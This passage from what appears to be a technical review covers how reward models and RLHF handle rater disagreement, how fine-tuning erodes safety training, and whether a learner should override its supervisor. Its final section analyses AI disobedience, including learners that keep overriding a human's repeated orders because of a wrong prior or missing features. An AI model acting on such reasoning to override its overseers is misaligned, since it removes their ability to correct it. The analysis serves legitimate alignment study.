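That 79 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because random judgements would have produced about the same figure. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all the answers they saw. If each judgement had been made independently at random with that chance of acceptance, about 80 per cent of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The evidence that these were considered judgements therefore has to come from the reasons participants wrote down, some of which appealed to local customs or practical concerns. A reward model also need not favour a single answer, since it can give two good answers nearly equal scores.

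*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) looks for evidence of why people disagreed when labelling posts. It uses HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 online posts in which three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. In the test set, 42.6 per cent of the disagreements were only between "hate speech" and "offensive". A concentration there is consistent with people drawing the line in different places, though careless raters would also confuse neighbouring categories most often.

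HateXplain also records which words each rater highlighted as the reason for a label. If raters disagreed because some had misread the post, they should have highlighted different words. But 58 per cent of the pairs who disagreed about hate speech and offensiveness shared more than half of their highlighted words, and some highlighted exactly the same ones. On average, pairs who disagreed overlapped as much as pairs who agreed. So misreading probably doesn't explain most of these disagreements. The overlap doesn't rule out that some raters read the post carefully but would have labelled it differently on another day. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three raters per post are too few to separate a stable difference from noise.

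Training on all the votes instead of the majority label didn't make the models more accurate. A model trained on majority labels was right on about 80 per cent of posts where raters agreed and 58 per cent of those where they disagreed. Training on the proportions of votes gave almost the same results. A model with a separate output for each of 106 raters fell to 54.5 per cent on the disputed posts, though it was less confident when it was wrong. These scores count the majority label as correct, so they don't measure how well a model preserves minority views. On a more relevant measure, how often a prediction for a disputed post matched a minority rater, all three models scored about 30 per cent.

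The type of task gives some indication of whether raters disagree because of errors or real differences in judgement. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, use a scale that runs from things anyone can count, such as the words in a document, to judgements that draw on a person's own beliefs, such as whether a sentence is sexist. They warn against forcing agreement on judgements that depend on beliefs, and retell a cautionary tale in which researchers wrote such strict rules for rating violence on television that the raters agreed closely, but put a show of funny home videos in the same category as a crime drama. For the company, whether a reply lists a side effect is near the countable end of the scale, and whether the reply is helpful is near the other end. Because the scale classifies tasks, the company can't use it to determine whether a particular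 label was a mistake.

### Answers with no preference behind them

A label can also come from someone who has no preference, in which case it isn't a mistake either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. They cite a 1964 study in which people who answered the same political questions at different times gave nearly random answers on some issues.

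Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, which contains people's ratings of chatbot answers, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated. In 20 per cent of the pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a request was, the figure was 36 per cent, but those pairs were less alike. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

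The researchers then classified 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had given clearly different ratings to the same prompt and answer. They judged that 25 reflected no preference. In one of these, a person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another 14 looked like opinions formed on the spot, as when someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Four looked like misreadings, and one looked like a real but unsettled view. These proportions apply only to inconsistent ratings, and they depend on the researchers' view of what content people could have a preference about.

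Less consistent raters in PluriHarms tended to give lower harm ratings, whereas random answers from people without opinions would only make every exception slower to learn. The more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average, and excluding the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues do not settle whether excluding inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

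### One reward for everyone

Suppose 100 reviewers each make ten comparisons between a short and a long reply about medicines. Ninety always prefer the short reply and ten always prefer the long one. A reward model that is given only the question and the replies fits these labels best by predicting "short" with 90 per cent confidence, which means scoring the short reply about 2.2 points higher. It would learn the same gap if all 100 reviewers preferred short replies and misclicked one time in ten. Each label from the ten dissenters takes 3.32 bits to encode, the same as a misclick, even though anyone who knew which reviewer gave it could predict it perfectly.

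This loss occurs because no rule about questions and replies, however long, can predict which comparisons a dissenter will judge. A preference for simple hypotheses isn't the cause, so lowering the compression weight λ to zero would only let the model memorise individual labels. *Diverging Preferences* likewise found that standard reward models fail to account for disagreement between annotators.

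A preference for simplicity starts to matter once the data include who gave each label. Naming the ten dissenters among 100 reviewers takes about 44 bits. Encoding the 1,000 labels takes 469 bits if the dissent is treated as 10 per cent noise, but almost none once the dissenters are named, so a plain MDL learner would name them. With only one comparison per reviewer, naming them would save just 47 bits, and the learner would gain almost nothing over listing the exceptional labels. At λ = 20, it would ignore the dissenters even with ten comparisons each. Whether compression removes a minority's preference therefore depends on how many labels each person supplies, just as the exception condition depends on the number of labels under an exception.

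The pooled reward model still retains some information about the minority, because the size of its score gap reflects that about one judgement in ten went the other way, but the next stage of training can remove even that information.

### How policy training favours one answer

When developers train the language model against the reward model, they also penalise it for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this step. The standard penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show what this objective does when people disagree. If a reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, the best solution for two answers satisfies

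policy odds = reference odds × (preference odds)^(1/β).

At β = 1, the final model's probabilities are the reference model's probabilities multiplied by people's preference probabilities, then rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the reference model favours answer A over answer B by 90 to 10, and people prefer A by 60 to 40. The products are 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the final model gives A with a probability of 0.54/0.58, or 93 per cent. Training made the model more one-sided, even though people's preferences were more balanced than the reference model's.

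Developers usually choose a much smaller penalty. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the preference odds to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. The effect is large even if the reference model is neutral:

| Reference model, A to B | People's preferences, A to B | β | Final model, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 60 to 40 | 1 | 60 to 40 |
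| 90 to 10 | 60 to 40 | 1 | 93 to 7 |
| 10 to 90 | 60 to 40 | 1 | 14 to 86 |
| 50 to 50 | 60 to 40 | 0.1 | 98 to 2 |
| 90 to 10 | 60 to 40 | 0.1 | 99.8 to 0.2 |
| 10 to 90 | 60 to 40 | 0.1 | 86 to 14 |

A large β keeps the model close to the reference model, which may give the minority's answer more often than the majority's, as in the third row. With a small β, the model almost always gives the majority's answer. With no penalty, a majority of 51 per cent is enough for the model to give A every time. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the model practically never gives the minority's answer.

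They also drew pairs of answers to the same prompt from a 7-billion-parameter reference model and found that one answer was usually far more likely than the other. Length may be part of the reason, since an answer's probability is a product with one factor for each word or word fragment. The reward model's preferences between the same answers were much more even.

These formulas describe the best solution to the training objective, which real training may not reach. Compression causes none of the effect. The effect persists when the reward model is perfect, and it would persist even if the minority's preference took only one bit to state. A developer who found that a model ignored a minority could therefore be wrong to blame the reward model for treating the minority as noise.

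Changing the penalty can preserve the split in people's preferences. Xiao and colleagues derived a version that rewards the model for spreading its probability over different answers, so that if people prefer one answer to another 60 to 40, the model produces the two answers in that ratio. Unrestricted, this version also spread probability over gibberish, because most possible strings of words are meaningless and the reward model doesn't score them reliably. They then applied it only to answers that were plausible under the reference model. This reduced their measure of the mismatch between the final model and the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for one model and from 1.16 to 0.68 for another.

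Slocum and colleagues instead split the KL penalty into two parts with separate weights, one for variety and one for staying close to the reference model. With the right weights, their method also gives proportional results in theory, but in practice answer quality fell at those weights. They suggest that some of the disagreement in the data is random error. In that case, exaggerating the majority's lead works like taking a vote. If 40 per cent of reviewers misclicked on a question with one right answer, a model that gave that answer 98 per cent of the time would be better than one that gave it 60 per cent of the time.

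### Learning each person's preferences

Answering in proportion to people's preferences doesn't necessarily give them what they want either. If 60 per cent of customers want short replies and the rest want long ones, a model that always writes short replies satisfies 60 per cent of them. A model that writes short replies 60 per cent of the time, regardless of who is asking, satisfies only 52 per cent on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). To satisfy everyone, the model needs information about which length each customer wants.

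Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested whether a reward model can learn this from existing data. Their model represents each answer as a long list of numbers taken from an existing reward model, and scores it with one set of shared weights plus a personal adjustment for each user. They then set the personal adjustments to zero and measured how much accuracy the model lost on new comparisons.

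On Community Alignment, a dataset with a median of 225 comparisons per person for the 200 people studied, it lost less than 0.1 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. On PRISM, adjustments fitted to the right person predicted choices no better than those fitted to someone else. Fitting an adjustment for a new user from five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, because the adjustment mostly captured noise.

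A preference for simplicity doesn't explain this result. Training penalised large personal adjustments, but the adjustments were just as useless without that penalty. The method was also capable of finding personal preferences. In an artificial dataset whose users had conflicting tastes, a user's own adjustment was about 40 points more accurate than someone else's. When the researchers added two opposing preferences to the PRISM data, the model's accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent.

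Eldagla and colleagues caution that real users may still have individual preferences that are weaker than the planted ones or take another form. The inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues found in PRISM is another possible reason, because a personal adjustment can't predict answers that the person wouldn't repeat.

High reported accuracy in this area can also be misleading. Eldagla and colleagues traced much of an earlier method's accuracy to a formatting bug. The software had stored preferred answers as plain text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore pick the preferred answer by looking for brackets, a rule with a very short description. When the bug was fixed, accuracy fell from about 98 per cent to 59 per cent.

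Training with information about groups has worked better, at least when the groups are clear-cut. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) first train a reward model on everyone, with each user's identity and past choices as input. They then train another copy on each minority group, and finally train a single model to reproduce the score gaps of whichever copy suits each user. This final model doesn't need group labels, but it still needs the user's identity and history.

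| Accuracy on | Standard reward model | Personalised model | PAFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM, minority | 56.7% | 70.3% | 75.0% |
| Personal-LLM, majority | 87.9% | 89.3% | 91.1% |
| DSP, minority | 31.5% | 69.7% | 74.5% |
| DSP, majority | 78.8% | 78.4% | 78.7% |

The standard model did worse than chance on the minority users of DSP because it applied the majority's preferences to them. Most of the improvement came from telling the model who the user was, and the group training added about 5 points. A model trained further on only the minority's data reached 82.7 per cent accuracy for the minority, but its accuracy for the majority fell to 49.4 per cent.

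These results probably differ from the previous study's because the data differ. In DSP, the researchers assigned every user one of five preference types, and three of those types had 5 per cent of users each. This design makes the minorities consistent, like the preferences that Eldagla and colleagues planted. Zhao and colleagues therefore show that a reward model can serve a consistent minority without harming the majority, but a developer first has to find out whether a real dataset contains such a minority and who belongs to it.

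### Asking the same person again

Asking people the same question more than once can help with this, because it helps distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency in one person's answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of personalised answers, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. When their first preference was only slight, they chose the same answer again in 17 of 29 cases, not much better than chance. If each person has a stable preference and errs independently each time, 68 per cent agreement corresponds to an error rate of 20 per cent.

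Other judgements are much steadier. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then showed them some pairs again after a delay and in reverse order. No repeated rating differed from the original by more than one point. Agreement between people was much lower, with scores between 0.33 and 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Each rater seems to have had a stable standard, but the standards differed from person to person, so averaging the ratings would have hidden a real difference. The two studies asked different questions of different people, so a company can't assume either figure applies to its own reviewers.

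Asking a person the same question several times also reduces random error. If they answer wrongly 20 per cent of the time, the majority of three independent answers is wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and the majority of five about 6 per cent. The gain may be smaller in practice, because people remember their earlier answers.

It does nothing for systematic error. Suppose the company asks its reviewers about the same long reply on medicines twice, and that those with a settled reason to approve it misclick 10 per cent of the time:

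| Why the reviewer approves the long reply | Chance of the same verdict twice |
|---|---|
| Wants the full list of side effects | 82% |
| Mistakes length for accuracy | 82% |
| Has no view and answers at random | 50% |

The test identifies the third reviewer but can't distinguish the first two.

Rewording the question catches some people whom repeating it misses, such as the rater who reacted to the phrasing of the reactor requests. But Ghafouri and colleagues point out that no consistency check can detect people who read a criterion differently and stick to their reading. One reviewer may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean reassuring, and each will answer consistently. The company would have to ask them what they thought they were judging to discover the difference. It could find the reviewer who mistakes length for accuracy by including some long replies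 that a pharmacist knows to be wrong.

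## Does a model's earlier training outweigh later human feedback?

Developers often train a model further after it has learned from human feedback, and the behaviour that reviewers approved can then fade, even if the feedback was good. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains this by treating a language model as a compression of a huge pretraining set together with a small feedback set. On this account, further training changes the model's fit to the small set far more than its fit to the large one, so its behaviour reverts towards what it learned in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues call this tendency elasticity.

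### The token tree

Ji and colleagues represent a dataset as a tree. Each response is a string of 0s and 1s that traces a path from the root, and each node's weight is the share of responses whose path passes through it. They cut the tree at the depth beyond which a model with limited parameters can't learn the weights. They then encode the remaining paths with a Huffman code, which gives common paths shorter codewords. If half of all responses begin with 00, a quarter with 01 and a quarter with 11, the codewords take 1, 2 and 2 bits. The average is 1.5 bits, compared with 2 for the uncoded paths.

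When a model compresses several datasets together, each node's weight is the average of its weights in the separate datasets, weighted by dataset size. Suppose 90 per cent of a million pretraining examples favour long replies, and 90 per cent of 1,000 feedback labels favour short ones. In the pooled tree, long replies have a weight of 900,100/1,001,000, or 89.9 per cent.

The normalised compression rate of a dataset Dᵢ within the pooled data D is

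γ(Dᵢ/D) = log M − γ(Dᵢ).

In the proof, γ(Dᵢ) is the average number of bits needed to encode a response from Dᵢ using the pooled weights, and M is the number of leaves in the cut tree. If every leaf were equally likely, encoding a response would take log M bits, so the normalised rate measures the bits saved. A higher rate means better compression, although the paper's text says the opposite.

### The elasticity theorem

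The theorem concerns a pretraining set D₁, a feedback set D₂ and a later disturbance D₃. The ratio k = |D₁|/|D₂| is very large, and l = |D₃|/|D₂| is very small. As the disturbance grows,

dγ(D₂/D)/dl = Θ(k · dγ(D₁/D)/dl),

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If there is a thousand times as much pretraining data as feedback, the feedback set's rate changes about a thousand times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the stiffer spring, which stands for the larger dataset, stretches less.

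The proof assumes that the datasets are independent and that their leaf weights follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few leaves have far more weight than the rest. Ji and colleagues call the Pareto assumption the main limitation of their theory.

The inverse proportion doesn't really depend on it, though. The pooled weights give D₁ and D₂ the shortest total code, and near that minimum a small change in the weights leaves the total almost unchanged. Any bits saved on one dataset must therefore be lost on the other. If one dataset has a thousandth as many examples as the other, its code length per example changes a thousand times as much.

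This also means that one rate must fall when the other rises, whereas the theorem states that both rise. The proof gets the wrong sign for D₁ because it drops a term of the same order as the one it keeps. Which dataset gets worse depends on what the disturbance contains. Adding 100 examples to the pool of long and short replies changes the total code lengths as follows:

| The 100 extra examples | Change for the pretraining set | Change for the feedback set |
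|---|---|---|
| All favour long replies | −0.13 bits | +0.13 bits |
| Half favour each | +0.52 bits | −0.51 bits |
| All favour short replies | +1.21 bits | −1.14 bits |

Evenly mixed examples, which are closest to the unrelated data in the theorem, make the feedback slightly easier to encode. A larger pretraining set would also make the feedback set less sensitive, because the same 100 examples would shift a larger pool less. So the theorem is no reason to expect feedback to fade faster as pretraining grows.

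### Joint compression and training in sequence

A joint code treats the pretraining text and the feedback as if developers had shuffled them together. In practice, developers train on the text first and the feedback afterwards. Ji and colleagues treat the two procedures as equivalent but don't prove it, and the example suggests they are very different. In the pooled tree, 1,000 labels lower the weight of long replies only from 90 to 89.9 per cent. A model whose training ended with those 1,000 labels could easily favour short replies.

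Small amounts of late training can change a model a great deal. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how short a program can be and still adapt a pretrained model to a task, counting any data or extra parameters in the program. Before adaptation, the three models they tested solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest model's score to 72.2 per cent. This fits the exception condition, in which a rule needs few examples if the model can already express it in few bits. However, the tasks tested abilities rather than values, and the researchers didn't test whether the changes would survive further training.

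Pooling also ignores context. If a model can tell the situations that feedback covers apart from the rest of its data, the pretraining examples don't compete with the feedback. Souly and colleagues found that, for behaviour tied to a specific circumstance, the number of examples mattered more than their share of the training data.

### Is it easier to go back than forward?

Ji and colleagues use "resistance" to mean a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution. To test for it, they fine-tuned Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024, and saved a copy after each third of the training. They then trained these copies on answers from earlier or later ones. For Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, the training loss was 0.159 when later copies were trained on earlier copies' answers and 0.202 when earlier copies were trained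 on later copies' answers.

The backward loss was lower in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. The comparisons overlap, but a result this consistent is unlikely to be chance. The gap ranged from 0.0002 (0.1719 against 0.1721) to 0.096.

A lower loss can reflect more predictable answers rather than resistance to feedback. The loss on a set of answers is the unpredictability of the answers themselves plus the mismatch between them and the model's predictions. If the unpredictability is 0.15 for the earlier copy's answers and 0.19 for the later copy's, and the mismatch is 0.01 in each direction, the losses are 0.16 and 0.20. These are nearly the same as in the Alpaca comparison, though neither direction requires a larger change. Measuring each copy's loss on its own answers would separate the two quantities.

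The later copy has also been in the earlier copy's state. This could make it easier to return to that state in any sequence of training, however much pretraining came before.

### Rebound

Ji and colleagues also report rebound, in which a model returns faster towards its pretrained behaviour the more developers have trained it away from that behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on smaller numbers of negative ones. Models that had seen more positive reviews started with higher scores, but they fell faster and ended lower before levelling off. The researchers found the same pattern with safe and unsafe answers. It also appeared when they trained on negative reviews before positive ones, so it isn't specific to desirable behaviour.

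In one model family, the initial fall was steeper in the models with 4 and 7 billion parameters than in the one with 0.5 billion. In TinyLlama, a model with about 1 billion parameters, it was also steeper after pretraining on 3 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) than on 2 trillion. Later researchers have reproduced the basic reversal in newer models, and no failed replication seems to have appeared.

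The results support the theorem less clearly. A model that starts higher has further to fall, so a steeper fall isn't surprising, although finishing lower is harder to explain. The theorem's formula doesn't include model size, and more pretraining should have made the feedback less sensitive.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, offer another explanation for the trend with pretraining data. They found that any change to a model's parameters, even random noise, did more damage after longer pretraining. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens followed instructions about 3 per cent worse after fine-tuning than the same model pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also did worse on reasoning and general knowledge, so fine-tuning had damaged abilities from pretraining rather than restoring them.

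The researchers didn't see this decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. They also note that copies saved during one pretraining run differ in learning rate (the size of the training steps) as well as in how much data they have seen. The difference in learning rate could also skew the TinyLlama comparison.

### Competing forces

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026), rebound depends on the model's current answers, not on the size of its pretraining set. Let S be the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer. For answers of a single token, and with a simplifying assumption about how training on one token affects others, a small training step changes S in proportion to

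S(1 − S) × [F − S·N₊ + (1 − S)·N₋].

F, the driving force, is positive if the training data resemble the model's acceptable answers more than its unacceptable ones. The other two terms make up the rebound force. N₊ measures how concentrated the model's acceptable answers are. It is the sum of their squared probabilities, given that the answer is acceptable, so it equals 1 if the model always gives the same acceptable answer and 0.1 if it gives ten equally often. N₋ is the same measure for unacceptable answers.

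Suppose the model answers acceptably 90 per cent of the time and its unacceptable answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities. If it has only one acceptable answer, the rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If it has ten, the force is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08, about eleven times weaker.

This formula has no term for pretraining. The rebound terms move S towards a balance between the two kinds of answer, which is 50 per cent if both kinds are equally narrow. The formula can therefore explain why a one-sided model is unstable, but not why it would settle at its pretrained behaviour.

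Huang and colleagues tested the account on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Opposing training quickly returned the models to their starting level, whether they had first been trained to behave well or badly. Unlike Ji and colleagues, they found that the return was rapid however long the initial training had lasted.

To test whether narrow training makes a behaviour easier to lose, researchers taught models to refuse harmful requests using four sets of refusals, ranging from one fixed sentence to answers in ten styles. The models started out equally safe, but those trained on narrower sets lost the behaviour faster, even when the later training was on ordinary instructions. A single fixed refusal is a very short rule, so a minimum description length (MDL) learner would adopt it after few examples, but these results suggest it would also be easy to lose.

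The theory assumes that how training examples influence each other stays roughly stable, so it applies only to fairly short fine-tuning. The researchers couldn't measure the theory's forces in real models, so they describe their experiments as consistent with the theory rather than as a direct test of it.

### Which examples cause the reversal?

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extend elasticity to individual training examples. They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 of 15,000 harmless instructions, choosing either the examples with the largest gradients, which called for the largest changes to the model, or examples with gradients near the median size.

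| Model and examples | KL divergence from the pretrained model | KL divergence from the safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, median gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, median gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Fine-tuning on examples with large gradients left both models closer to their pretrained versions and further from their safety-trained ones, and it harmed safety more. Attacks on the Qwen model succeeded 2.1 per cent of the time before fine-tuning, 5.8 per cent after fine-tuning on examples with median gradients, and 18.4 per cent after fine-tuning on those with the largest gradients.

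There is weaker evidence that these examples specifically reverse the safety training. Their gradients pointed somewhat more towards the pretrained parameters, but only in the final layer, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41. Many of the examples called for short answers to questions that the model would have answered at length, so this mismatch in format may explain part of the effect without any general influence from the pretraining data.

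### Forgotten or treated as noise?

A learner that treats feedback as noise never adopts the rule behind it. In the rebound experiments, the models' scores show that they did adopt the behaviour, which they then lost during later training. This is closer to forgetting, though Huang and colleagues found that the models hadn't forgotten everything.

They took models whose behaviour had returned to its starting level and measured the average log probability per token that the models gave to the original training answers. For Gemma 2 2B and one set of safe answers, this average was −1.376 with no training, −1.152 after 128 steps of the first stage and −1.041 after 1,024 steps. Encoding the answers took about 0.48 fewer bits per token with the 1,024-step model than with the untrained one, although the two behaved equally safely.

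Some of this gain may come from the later training, which covered similar topics. The gain increased with the length of the first stage, which is better evidence, and it did so in all three repetitions for safety and for film reviews. Models with a longer first stage also relearned the behaviour faster when the researchers returned to the original data. Training on a small, narrow set of bad advice can make a model misbehave much more broadly. A little ordinary training corrected this misbehaviour, but it too returned faster when the model was trained on the bad advice again.

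### When the data arrive

The order of the data makes no difference in a joint code, but it does in experiments. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that mixing even a small fraction of the later training data into pretraining helped models retain the resulting abilities much better through further fine-tuning. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes two 32-billion-parameter models that had learned a desired behaviour. Further training on harmless, unrelated data moved both back towards the base model's level, but the model that had been trained on documents about the behaviour between pretraining and fine-tuning retained it better.

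*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of text, with or without added documents about AI systems behaving well, then gave them all the same later training. Each test question described a situation and offered one acceptable and one unacceptable action. Before the later training, the model without the added documents chose the unacceptable action 45 per cent of the time, and the model with them did so 9 per cent of the time. After it, when the models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34 and 9 per cent.

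Earlier training clearly mattered here, probably because of its content. The documents added to pretraining dealt with the same kinds of situation as the questions, while the safety examples in later training mostly concerned other risks. Quantity doesn't explain the effect, since the added documents came to about 5.5 billion tokens and the main stage of later training to about 4 billion. Adding the documents only during the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit.

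Not every effect of pretraining persisted. A model that had read extra documents about AI systems behaving badly started worse than the ordinary model, at 51 per cent, but was better after both had the same later training. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more of the bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier for later training to target.

If the company fine-tunes its model on questions about deliveries, the model could therefore lose the exception for medicines, even though no reviewer has contradicted it. Testing the model on medicines afterward would show that the exception is missing, but not why. If the model never had enough labels to learn the exception, the company needs to collect more. If later training overrode it, repeating some of the old labels may be enough, since the models that Huang and colleagues studied relearned quickly. The company can tell these cases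 apart only if it also tested the model before the delivery training.

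## When is a learner right to override its supervisor?

A learner that has discounted some of its feedback will sometimes receive an order that conflicts with what it has learned. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this as a game between a robot and a human who gives it orders. The paper proves that a robot with a correct model of the human does at least as well by acting on its own estimate of her preferences as by always obeying. If its model leaves out something she cares about, it can do worse than if it always obeyed.

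### The supervision game

In each round, the supervisor orders an action, and the learner either carries it out or does something else. Both want the same outcome, but only the supervisor knows what it is. Each action a has a list of features φ(a), such as the length of a reply, and its reward is the weighted sum θ·φ(a). The learner has to infer the weights θ from the orders. Milli and colleagues analyse a version in which the rounds are independent.

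The supervisor is noisily rational, meaning that she orders action a with a probability proportional to

e^(θ·φ(a)/β).

Here β measures how random her orders are (it is unrelated to the KL penalty in RLHF). Near β = 0 she always orders the best action, and at very high β she picks at random. With two actions worth 1 and 0, she orders the better one 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 62 per cent at β = 2.

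The game has two measures of the learner's behaviour:

obedience = P(the learner carries out the order)

autonomy advantage = E[reward of the learner's action − reward of the ordered action].

At β = 1 in the two-action example, a learner that always obeys earns 0.73 on average. A learner that knows the weights earns 1, so the autonomy advantage can't exceed 0.27.

A learner can earn more than an obedient one only in rounds where it disobeys, because their rewards are otherwise equal. The reward is linear in the weights, so an action's expected reward is its reward under the average weights, given all the orders so far. The best learner picks the action with the highest expected reward. The ordered action is one of its options, so if its model is correct, it does at least as well on average as it would by obeying.

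This learner always obeys only if the supervisor always orders the best action. Otherwise it does better by disobeying some orders, much as strong students outperformed weaker supervisors by disagreeing with some of their labels. Any learner whose estimate converges to the true weights eventually reaches the largest possible advantage over always obeying, and from then on it follows an order only when the order is optimal.

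Milli and colleagues simulated the game with 10 actions and 10 features, drawing all weights and features from a standard normal distribution and setting β to 2. The learner's advantage rose towards the maximum while its obedience fell. When supervisors were more erratic, the learner could eventually gain more, but it gained more slowly because their orders were poorer evidence.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt?

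The simulated learner used maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the orders most probable, however implausible those weights seemed beforehand. Milli and colleagues prove that such a learner follows its first order whenever some allowed weights would make the ordered action the best one. The proof requires a generous cap on the size of the weights, because otherwise larger weights would always fit better. A learner that starts with a prior belief about the weights is not guaranteed to follow its first order under these conditions.

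Suppose a learner is 95 per cent sure that its supervisor prefers a short reply to a long one. The preferred reply is worth 1, the other 0, and β = 1. The supervisor orders the long reply. A maximum likelihood learner sends it. The learner with the prior raises its probability that she prefers the long reply from 5 to only 12.5 per cent, so it sends the short one. It also overrules her second order, but complies with the third. If it assumed that β was 2, it would not comply until the sixth. The maximum likelihood learner would act the same under either assumption, because doubling β doubles its estimated weights, which leaves its ranking of actions unchanged.

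MDL is one of the methods that use a prior, because choosing the shortest total description is equivalent to giving a hypothesis of L bits a prior weight of 2^−L and picking the most probable one. In this example, the preference for long replies would take 4.2 more bits to describe, and each order adds 1.4 bits of evidence for it. The guarantee about first orders therefore doesn't cover an MDL learner.

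A much smaller difference can be enough to make a learner override someone. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot building a shape out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more. The human wants both new blocks at the side, but the robot thinks she probably wants one at the side and one on top. She puts hers at the side. Someone who wanted two side blocks would always do this, and someone who wanted one of each would do it half the time, so her move doubles the odds of her real goal. If the robot began with more than two-thirds confidence in the wrong goal, it still favors that goal and puts its block on top. No other move by the human would have corrected it. In MDL terms, the robot can't be corrected in that round if the wrong goal's description is more than 1 bit shorter than the right one's.

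A robot using maximum likelihood would have interpreted her move correctly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac keep the prior but have the robot assume that she chooses her moves partly to inform it. When she uses a side block, the robot then infers that she wants two of them, because someone who wanted one of each would have used the top. This works fully only if she almost never makes mistakes.

### When the model leaves something out

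All the proofs about the autonomy advantage assume that the learner has the right features. When Milli and colleagues removed some, the learner obeyed less than with the correct model, and its advantage could become negative. Adding irrelevant features instead made it obey more than with the correct model, and its advantage still approached the maximum.

Suppose the company's model scores 1 for a right reply and 0 for a wrong one, reviewers' orders are right 90 per cent of the time, and a fifth of questions are about medicines. If the model has the right features, it eventually answers everything correctly, which gives it an advantage of 0.1 over following orders. If it considers only length, it gets every medicine question wrong, so it is right 80 per cent of the time and its advantage is −0.1. It would then do better by overriding the reviewers only if their orders were right less than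 80 per cent of the time.

Such a learner can also find an order impossible to explain. Suppose it can send replies of 50, 90 or 150 words, and the reviewer orders the 90-word one because only that reply mentions a dangerous interaction. If the learner considers only length, a positive weight makes the longest reply best and a negative weight makes the shortest best. No weight makes the middle one best. At β = 1, the weight that makes the order most probable is about −0.004 per word, which gives these predictions:

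| Reply | Learner's predicted chance that the reviewer orders it |
|---|---|
| 50 words | 40% |
| 90 words (the actual order) | 34% |
| 150 words | 26% |

The learner concludes that the reviewer likes short replies and made a mistake, so it sends the 50-word reply. Even if she repeats the order a hundred times, its estimate stays the same. If the learner had a second feature for whether a reply mentions the interaction, one order would have been enough.

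Leaving out a feature is one form of simplicity, but MDL penalizes features without excluding them. In this example, each order takes 1.57 bits to encode without the interaction feature and almost none with it. If the feature and its weight take 20 bits to state, a plain MDL learner adopts them after 13 such orders. Until then, it makes the same mistake as a learner that can't represent the interaction, which never corrects it. At λ = 10, the MDL learner makes the mistake for 127 orders.

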